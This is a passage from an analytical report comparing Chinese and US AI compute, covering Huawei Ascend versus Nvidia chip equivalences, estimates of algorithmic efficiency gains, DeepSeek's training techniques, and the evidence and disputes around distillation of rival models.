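Liang treated four of Huawei's Ascend chips as equal to one Nvidia B-series chip. Cunningham's engineering estimate supports that ratio for serving users, where one Nvidia GB300 does the work of three to five Ascends. For training, he estimates that one GB300 does the work of eight to ten.

Huawei's Ascend 950DT falls further behind Nvidia's GB300 in training than in serving because the two jobs are limited by different things. Serving depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the GB300 has only about twice as much. Training depends more on arithmetic, where the GB300 is about five times as fast. Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, so Huawei's clusters lose roughly another factor of two to slow links, crashes and restarts.

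Under these ratios, DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends are equivalent to 3,200 to 5,300 GB300s for serving and 1,600 to 2,000 for training. If they are Ascend 950s, the usual conversion counts them as 8,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3,200 GB300s. That figure is reasonable for serving but overstates their training capacity by 60% to 100%.

Making up for weaker chips by buying more of them is expensive. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, matching one B300 in training would take $160,000 to $200,000 of Ascends, four to five times the price of the B300. In serving, it would take one and a half to two and a half times the price. Electricity is less of a problem, since Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300.

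Software widens the gap in practice. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, as unstable and poorly documented. They also report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for serving and keep Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading Chinese labs still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic chips.

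### LongCat-2.0 as a worked case

Meituan, a Chinese food delivery and local services company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It is the best public test of what such chips can do in a large training run. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active on average, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The token estimate is

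$$6 \times (48 \times 10^{9}) \times (35 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is almost the same as V4-Pro's.

Meituan didn't name the chip, but it said that each one had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series, so Cunningham infers the older Ascend 910B, with 64 gigabytes, or something similar. A 910B can do about 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At the 30% utilisation that Cunningham assumes for Ascends, the chip estimate gives

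$$t = \frac{1.0 \times 10^{25}}{50{,}000 \times (3.76 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.3} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 21 days if nothing ever stops. Large clusters do stop, for failures, restarts and saving the state of the run. Cunningham assumes that they make progress between 40% and 75% of the time, which stretches the run to between 28 and 52 days. His central estimate is 33 days, or 1.7 million chip-days.

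At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, the same work would take about 350,000 H800-days. Meituan's 50,000 chips therefore did the work of about 10,000 H800s, or about 4,000 GB300s. On paper, they were equivalent to 19,000 H100s. Treating them as 50,000 H100s overstates the cluster's effective size about fivefold.

Meituan's claim is plausible, but several numbers in the calculation come from other sources. The 30% comes from a Huawei run on about 6,000 chips, and a cluster eight times larger could do worse. At 20%, the run would take about 50 days, which is still feasible. Meituan hasn't published the run's length, utilisation or failure rate. It says the run finished without going back to an earlier saved state, but outsiders can't verify this. DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the released weights, which is consistent with Meituan's account.

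Chinese chips can evidently supply $10^{25}$ FLOP for one run, though third-party benchmarks put LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and below the leading models.

### Huawei's future output and the gap

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has had 81,000 H100-equivalents since August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects the site to reach about 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December and 141,000 in early 2028. These estimates are based on satellite images of cooling equipment, company disclosures and assumptions about which chips fill the racks. Horinger's current capacity is about a twentieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and its 910B and 910C chips would deliver less in training than the H100-equivalent figure suggests. Huawei owns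 the site, so no single lab can count on all of its capacity.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of that, and at most 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Huawei's main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

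That forecast allows for rapid growth in Chinese memory production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly three times to nine. The gap in total computing power would then be about 100 times ($11 \times 9$) in 2028. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times China's whole domestic supply that year, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

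After 2028, the chips' weakness becomes the larger problem. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, partly because controls on chipmaking equipment keep its manufacturer, SMIC, from making denser transistors. Huawei plans to stack layers of transistors, but its first Ascend chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip made with a more advanced process. These forecasts depend on Chinese factories, smuggling and US policy, so the 2028 figures are more reliable than any for 2030.

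Huawei is closing the gap with Nvidia in the number of chips but falling further behind in computing power. Nvidia sold 5.6 times as many chips as Huawei made in 2025, and Epoch AI's 2026 estimates put the ratio at about 3.9. But Nvidia's best chip is already about seven times as fast as Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects it to be 17.5 times as fast in 2027. If Huawei kept making a quarter as many chips, Nvidia's lead in total output would grow from about 25 times to about 70. This is a recent reversal, since in July 2025 Blablová and Rahman described Chinese chips as catching up, with the best one only three times slower than Nvidia's.

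The trend for the labs also depends on how many Nvidia chips they can get. The 750,000 Ascends in Huawei's 2026 output that suit training are equivalent to about 75,000 to 94,000 Nvidia GB300s for that work. The 36,000 Nvidia Blackwells in Malaysia equal about 40% to 50% of that, so a few licensing decisions in Washington could change China's training capacity as much as several months of Huawei's production would.

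Cunningham is more optimistic about what Chinese chips can do. He estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, and that 50,000 to 100,000 chips of that class could support the whole development programme if a lab had them for much of a year. Huawei may make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, which would be enough for a few such programmes if it concentrated them. But it has many customers, and DeepSeek's allocation was 16,000. Liang expects Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

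Liang attributes 800 billion active parameters to the US leaders, and a model of that size needs about seven times K3's compute. On Cunningham's figures, 100,000 Ascend 950DTs would take nearly six months to pre-train it, and the 200,000 that Liang mentioned to investors would take about three months.

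## Estimating what better algorithms contribute

Analysts can estimate the compute behind a model, the $C$ in $E = A \times C$, by counting chips and FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency, the $A$, is harder because nobody can observe it directly. Analysts infer it from how much compute different models needed to reach the same performance. Estimates of how fast it improves range from about 1.6 to 60 times a year, mostly because the estimates measure different things.

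### Estimates from past models

The figure that most people quote comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each one predicted standard test texts. They then fitted a formula that links a model's prediction error to its size and its training text:

$$\text{error} = \frac{a}{\left(N e^{g_N y}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{\left(D e^{g_D y}\right)^{\beta}}$$

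Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $y$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. In the exponential terms, each year of better methods has the same effect as enlarging the model and its training text by a fixed percentage. Since compute is about $6ND$, adding $g_N$ and $g_D$ gives the growth rate of effective compute. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

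The method can't separate better algorithms from better data, since both reduce the error. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date, but the labs with the most compute often have better ones. Epoch AI says that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is larger than any gain Ho and colleagues saw in their data.

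A newer approach replaces prediction error with benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They modelled a system's capability as

$$\theta = k \ln C + b$$

where $k$ is the benefit of extra compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. To estimate $k$, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average over three generations of Llama was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6 times a year. The result is very sensitive to $k$. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. If they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most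 capable models, the figure rose to 9.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is based on the smallest training run that reached each score on Artificial Analysis's index between 2023 and 2025. The computing needed to reach a given score fell by a median factor of 16 a year across score levels, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year, so the method is very noisy. Readers of the full post also objected that newer models are more tuned to benchmarks and often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use. The post's overall guess, which allows for other evidence, is a factor of 20 a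 year.

### Estimates from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues investigated the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern Transformer, switched its components back to older versions and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components cut compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements since the LSTM cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate savings would have given 21.7. Multiplying the advertised savings of a lab's techniques will therefore usually overstate the total.

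Including published estimates for other improvements, such as expert routing and better data, still brought the total gain to less than 100 times at this small scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and to "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Both save more compute as training runs grow. At a typical 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, they estimate savings of 352 times from the Transformer, 3.7 times from the correction and 2.6 times from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. But that budget is at least ten thousand times larger than any run in their experiments, so the 352 figure is a long extrapolation.

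Data might explain much of the rest. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models on every combination of yearly public recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest recipe and dataset improved compute efficiency over the oldest by only 1.57 times a year, about half the usual estimate. Patel and Han suggest that many recipe improvements matter mainly because they keep very large runs from breaking down, which small runs can't show.

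The table adds three estimates from 2026. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They found a 7.5-fold gain, shared by all developers, between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's figure is a judgement that also covers post-training. The figure in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures how fast the price of running open-weight models fell at a fixed score, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

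| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | pre-training, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1 times | depends on scale |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | benchmark scores of the most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | cheapest model to match an existing score | 20 times (overall guess) | 2 to 200 |
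| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | gains shared by all developers | about 3.5 times | not comparable |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | all training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Patel and Han, September 2026 | small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, October 2026 | cost of running open-weight models | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.75 |

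The estimates for pre-training alone cluster around a 2 to 3 times efficiency gain a year, and post-training adds to that. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pre-training compute, though reasoning models also cost more to run. For a lab trying to match a model someone else has already released, the relevant rate is the faster catch-up rate, perhaps 10 to 20 times a year. A rate of 3 times a year is a fairer comparison for judging whether a lab's own pre-training methods are unusually good.

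### What DeepSeek's techniques save

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an analyst can check which shortage each one relieves. The methods' savings are measured in different units, and several don't reduce the compute needed for pre-training.

**Latent attention** saves memory when a model generates text. Each attention layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In long texts, this key-value cache fills the chip's fast memory, and moving it around limits speed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how V3 compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector. With V3's settings, a layer stores 576 numbers per token instead of the 32,768 in standard attention, a 57-fold reduction. Many rivals had already adopted simpler ways to shrink the cache, so DeepSeek's advantage over them was less than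 57-fold. The technique mainly helps a lab that is short of chips for serving users or for generating attempts in reinforcement learning.

**Sparse expert routing** saves arithmetic. A dense model with V3's 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as much arithmetic per token, but it would probably also be better. For equal quality, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that routing saves a factor of about 2, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests a factor of 3 for DeepSeek's more refined version. Routing requires enough memory for all the experts and fast links to send tokens to them. The links between DeepSeek's H800 machines were slow, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines. It also adjusted the routing after every training step to spread the work evenly among the experts.

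8-bit training saves arithmetic time and memory, but it falls short of the theoretical doubling of speed because some steps need more precise numbers. DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens, and the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, so DeepSeek regularly moved the running totals into a more precise format. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have built-in support for similar fine-grained formats, so they provide part of what DeepSeek had to engineer by hand.

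**Multi-token prediction** adds a small module that predicts the token after the next one during training, which gives the model more to learn from each piece of text. DeepSeek saw better benchmark scores, but this gain in quality is hard to express as an amount of compute saved. After training, the module can speed up serving by drafting tokens for the main model to check. DeepSeek reports that the main model accepts 85% to 90% of the drafts, which makes generation about 1.8 times as fast.

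**Sparse attention** reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Sparse attention adds a selection step, which takes little computation, to pick a limited number of relevant earlier tokens. In a text of 100,000 tokens, a token has 50,000 predecessors on average, so comparing it with only 2,000 of them cuts the work of the main step 25-fold. The overall saving is smaller because the selection step still scans all earlier tokens. DeepSeek introduced the technique in an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025 and cut the price of its developer service by more than half at the same time. The price cut is only indirect evidence of the saving, since companies also cut prices to win customers.

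**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) saves memory and compute in reinforcement learning. The earlier standard method trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will score, so that training can reward attempts that do better than expected. GRPO instead has the main model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average score. The lab no longer has to store and train a critic, which can be as large as the main model, but it still has to generate all the attempts, which takes most of the time.

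Only expert routing and 8-bit training greatly reduce the chip-hours needed for pre-training. A lab that uses both might need 3 to 6 times fewer chip-hours than one that uses neither. But nobody outside the leading US labs knows how many of those labs still trained dense models in 16-bit numbers by late 2024, so this saving doesn't establish that DeepSeek was ahead of them.

### Was V3 on trend?

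In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that V3 was roughly what the long-run trend predicted. He estimated that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. The US models closest to V3 in ability, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had finished training 9 to 12 months earlier. By the end of 2024, a lab should therefore have been able to match them for a third or a quarter of the cost. He also thought V3 was worse than those models by a margin equivalent to a factor of two in compute, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's $5.6 million was four to nine times cheaper.

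Only Anthropic can check Sonnet's cost, and Amodei had reasons to play down a rival. A comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o uses FLOP instead. Epoch AI's guess for o1, which it assumes OpenAI built on GPT-4o, puts GPT-4o at about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 12 times V3's total. The table shows the saving that the trend would predict if V3 was worse by Amodei's factor of two:

| Gain in efficiency per year | GPT-4o seven months older (release dates) | GPT-4o a year older (nearer Amodei's dates) |
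|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 3.6 times | 5.4 times |
| 4 times | 4.5 times | 8 times |
| 10 times | 7.7 times | 20 times |

V3's 12-fold gain exceeds five of the six predictions, by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3. But the o1 guess is speculative, and if GPT-4o took half as much compute, V3 would be close to the trend in most of the table. V3 looks better against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and used 11 times as many chip-hours. But Llama was a dense model, and a commenter on MIRI's post called it inefficient for its size, though the post's author replied that it looked right on trend.

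*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions whether efficiency has improved fourfold each year. At that rate, the total gain since the first large Transformers would be in the thousands. The essay estimates perhaps a tenfold gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, plus gains from data and engineering that are harder to measure. It suggests that Amodei may be counting work that merely keeps larger clusters running efficiently, which an outsider would record as more compute. If the true trend is slower than fourfold a year, V3 compares more favorably with it.

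V3 was therefore either on trend or up to about three times ahead of it. That is a respectable result, but much smaller than the hundredfold advantage many people inferred from the $5.6 million. Moonshot also reports a 2.5-fold gain in the year between Kimi K2 and K3, which is almost exactly the rate Ho and colleagues found for the whole field.

### Whether scarcity makes labs more efficient

There are good reasons to think that a shortage of compute pushes a lab to find more efficient algorithms. A lab that can't buy more compute has to look for savings, and Epoch AI suggests that such labs can also take more risks, since a failed run costs them less than it would cost a lab training at many times the scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs partly because compute kept growing. Under a lasting limit on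 compute, they might find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

DeepSeek designed V3's routing limits and communication scheduling around the H800's slow links, which shows that scarcity affects what researchers work on. But much of this work compensated for those slow links, and it only brought V3's chips to the utilisation that Meta's H100s reached for Llama. Such gains are also limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

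There is little statistical evidence that a shortage of compute generally makes labs more efficient. Mertens and colleagues estimate how much performance each developer gets from its compute, relative to small developers. DeepSeek scores 2.3 times and Microsoft 60.5 times, although Microsoft was not short of chips. Microsoft's small Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text, may explain much of its score. Developers of smaller models seemed somewhat more efficient, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek's score could also be too low. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and tokens, and using total instead of active parameters for V3 would overstate its compute 18-fold. Their estimates also differ by 41 times between a developer's better and worse models, so a single score for each company leaves out much of the variation.

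A lab short of compute also has less of it for research experiments. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, two of the labs with the most compute, developed large Transformer models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This shows that labs with large clusters got there first, but it doesn't prove that the ideas needed large clusters. A small lab may still be unable to recognise a good idea, because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, an improvement that helps at scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small test. The Chinchilla correction is an example. Researchers corrected the flawed 2020 recipe only in 2022, partly because the error made little difference until runs became very large, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs.

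At the frontier, compute matters more than methods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute in the earliest period they study and 88% in the latest, which ends in March 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year, faster than most estimates of progress in pre-training algorithms. Methods matter much more for matching an older level of performance. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the same period. Labs short of compute can therefore look very efficient when they match earlier models, but much less so when they try to build the best one.

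### How quickly methods spread

Reasoning models are the clearest test of how fast a constrained lab can copy a breakthrough. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it worked. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model about ten weeks later and released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic had reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. The real delay was longer, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Even so, knowing that an approach works saves rivals much of the search, and copying it can take little computing power. The work on R1 added only about 5% to the chip-hours that V3 had taken.

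Copying doesn't always go so well. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, an academic team used the few public details to build a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half the compute but scored 80.3 on the main accuracy measure, against 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI adds that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move on in that time.

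Leading labs also learn methods from constrained ones, and DeepSeek makes this easy by publishing papers and model weights. Amodei praised V3's handling of the key-value cache and its expert routing in the essay where he called the model on trend, so at least one leading competitor had studied them. Other constrained labs benefit too. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on a design much like V3's, including latent attention. Outsiders can't see which of DeepSeek's methods the US labs have adopted, because those labs rarely disclose their designs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how small developers catch up with large ones, notes that keeping methods private could slow the small developers substantially.

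### When an advance narrows the gap

A better algorithm narrows the gap in effective compute between a constrained lab and its rivals only if it helps the constrained lab more, no matter how much compute it saves in total.

A lab can't surpass the leader's efficiency just by copying its methods. Suppose a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, and the leader then invents reasoning models, which improve results on some benchmarks as much as ten times the compute would. The lab's effective compute on those benchmarks drops to a hundredth of the leader's, and copying the method brings it back to a tenth. If the lab then found a better method of its own, the leader could copy that too.

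Algorithmic advances that save more compute at larger scale can widen the gap between labs. In an earlier version of Gundlach's results, which Epoch AI quotes, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 at $3 \times 10^{16}$. At that rate, a lab with ten times the compute gets a saving about 2.6 times as large. If the next big method behaved the same way, a tenfold gap in effective compute would become a 26-fold gap, measured against the old method. The gap would still be tenfold measured against the new method, but each tenfold increase in compute would raise capability more than before. These runs were tiny, so the exact figure means little for current models.

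Some advances favour the smaller lab. Patel and Han think that carefully filtered data helps small models more than large ones, since a large model has room to learn from lower-quality text too. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps a lab that is behind but does little for the stronger model's owner. Better use of weak chips helps only the labs that have to use them.

Cheaper serving can have the same effect, even when every lab adopts the same technique. If a technique halves the chips needed to serve the same number of users, the benefit to research depends on how many of a lab's chips were serving users in the first place:

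| Chips serving users before | Chips left for research and training, before | Chips left for research and training, after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (one reading of Alibaba's share) | 20% | 60% | 3 times |
| 50% (as at OpenAI in 2025) | 50% | 75% | 1.5 times |
| 5% (as at Z.ai in early 2025) | 95% | 97.5% | 1.03 times |

In this example, Alibaba's research would gain twice as much as OpenAI's from the same technique, and Z.ai's would gain almost nothing. A lab loses this benefit if it uses the freed chips to serve more users. For a lab like Alibaba, latent attention and sparse attention could therefore do more to close the gap in research than a new training method that other labs copy within months.

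## Estimating what distillation contributes

A lab that trails the leaders can copy their published methods. It can also distil their models, which means training its own models on their output. Distillation is an ordinary technique, and DeepSeek used it to combine its own specialist models into V4. The dispute is over labs that distil a rival's model against the rival's terms of service, and over how much of their progress came from doing so. To estimate that, an analyst needs to know how much a student model gains from a stronger teacher, and how much of the teacher's output the lab had collected before it finished its own model.

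### Probabilities, answers and grades

In the original sense of the word, the student learns to match its teacher's probabilities. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's, training reduces

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. In ordinary training, the student sees only the token that actually came next, so the sum shrinks to one term. Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" 60%, "nurse" 30% and "surgeon" 10%. Matching its probabilities teaches the student all three numbers at once, whereas a written sentence shows only the word that the teacher happened to choose.

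Companies that sell access to a closed model don't supply the full set of probabilities, so a rival can't distil the model in this sense. The rival can only collect written answers and train on them like any other text. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 at the Allen Institute for AI, suggested calling this "synthetic data" in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026). Epoch AI also considers "distillation" inaccurate here, but almost everyone now uses the word this way, including the companies that accuse others of it. A lab can still match probabilities when it distils its own models or models whose weights it can download.

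*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four uses of a rival's model: writing training data, supplying chains of reasoning, cleaning data that the lab already has, and grading the student model's work. Grading matters in reinforcement learning because every attempt needs a score. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program has been correctly rewritten in another language. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as this kind of grader, for tasks scored against written criteria.

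Lambert doubts that this helped much. He wrote in *How distillation is used today* (August 2026) that grading by models during reinforcement learning is messy and that labs can't afford to use the strongest models for it at scale. He thinks distillation is useful mainly at the start of post-training, when a model needs examples of how to reason before it can learn from its own attempts.

### What a student gains from a teacher

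DeepSeek ran the best-known public experiment on distillation. When it released R1, it also trained several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Epoch AI lists the scores, in percent, on AIME, a hard mathematics contest; MATH, a set of easier contest problems; and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | Size compared with R1 | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
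|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 100% | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 86% | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 38% | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 19% | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 4% | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On MATH, a student a fifth the size of R1 kept 95% of R1's score. On the other two tests, even the largest student lost seven to nine points, and the smallest scored little above the 25% that guessing would earn on GPQA's four-option questions. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by several times for GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more for MATH. The MATH figure is far larger than the difference in model size, so Epoch AI is presumably comparing the students with models that reached the same scores without a teacher.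 It finds it suspicious that the gain varies so much between the two tests.

The training itself took very little compute. At about 5,000 tokens per example, the data came to 4 billion tokens, and one pass through them takes the 32-billion-parameter student

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about 640 chip-hours at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3. But Alibaba had already pre-trained the students on a huge amount of text, and DeepSeek had already paid for the teacher. The experiment shows what a teacher adds to a finished base model and says nothing about replacing the base model. (Epoch AI's notes describe it as distillation by matching probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes ordinary training on written examples, which is closer to what a lab can do with a rival's closed model.)

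Epoch AI also looked for evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they were distilled from. They do only slightly worse on many tests, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini just 56% of the time, but they are weaker on tasks that depend on recalling facts. Using fewer tokens or parameters also doesn't necessarily reduce compute by the same factor.

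The Olmo 3 figure also leaves out the computing used to make the data. The Olmo team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data, according to Interconnects, while V3's entire final run took 2.8 million chip-hours. The chips aren't identical, but the comparison shows how much work a teacher model can do. When a lab buys answers from a rival's model, that work runs on the rival's chips, and Lambert calls this a shortcut to more compute for any organisation short of GPUs.

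Epoch AI tentatively concludes that a compute-poor lab can become several times more compute-efficient across a broad set of abilities. It doubts that this gain is large enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

DeepSeek's compute figures for R1 allow a rough check on one part of this. DeepSeek made R1's starting examples partly with R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone. A lab that could get such examples from a rival might skip R1-Zero and use 46,000 H800-hours where DeepSeek used 147,000. That would cut compute for the reasoning stage by a factor of 3.2, but total compute for V3 and R1 together by only about 3%. Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of compute now, so the same saving would be a larger share of the total today.

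R1-Zero also shows that a lab can manage without a teacher model. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) uses this as his main evidence that people oversell distillation. He argues that distilled data gets a model started on a kind of problem, and that most of the improvement then comes from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A lab without distilled data can let the model try each problem many times and train on the successes. This works but uses more compute. Beren's own company, Zyphra, distils from other models, so he has some stake in the question but also first-hand knowledge of the practice.

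### The accusations and the replies

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges in total, each a request to the model and its reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mostly about coding and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis and operating a computer, and DeepSeek had over 150,000, on reasoning and grading. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three had replied publicly. That month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

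In the same post, Anthropic cited the campaigns in defense of the chip controls, arguing that the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so isn't evidence that the controls have failed. Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders can't check its counts or how it traced the traffic to each lab. As the labs' rival, Anthropic had no reason to make the numbers look small, which makes DeepSeek's low total more believable than it would be from a neutral source, but that total includes only what Anthropic noticed.

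In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a widely used compression technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

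In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the accusation against Kimi K3 and also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. US officials said Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, on a large scale. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quoted AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

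Xian is probably right that Fable 5 came too late to affect K3, and Lambert thinks so too. But the reply doesn't address older American models, which Moonshot could have used for months before the launch.

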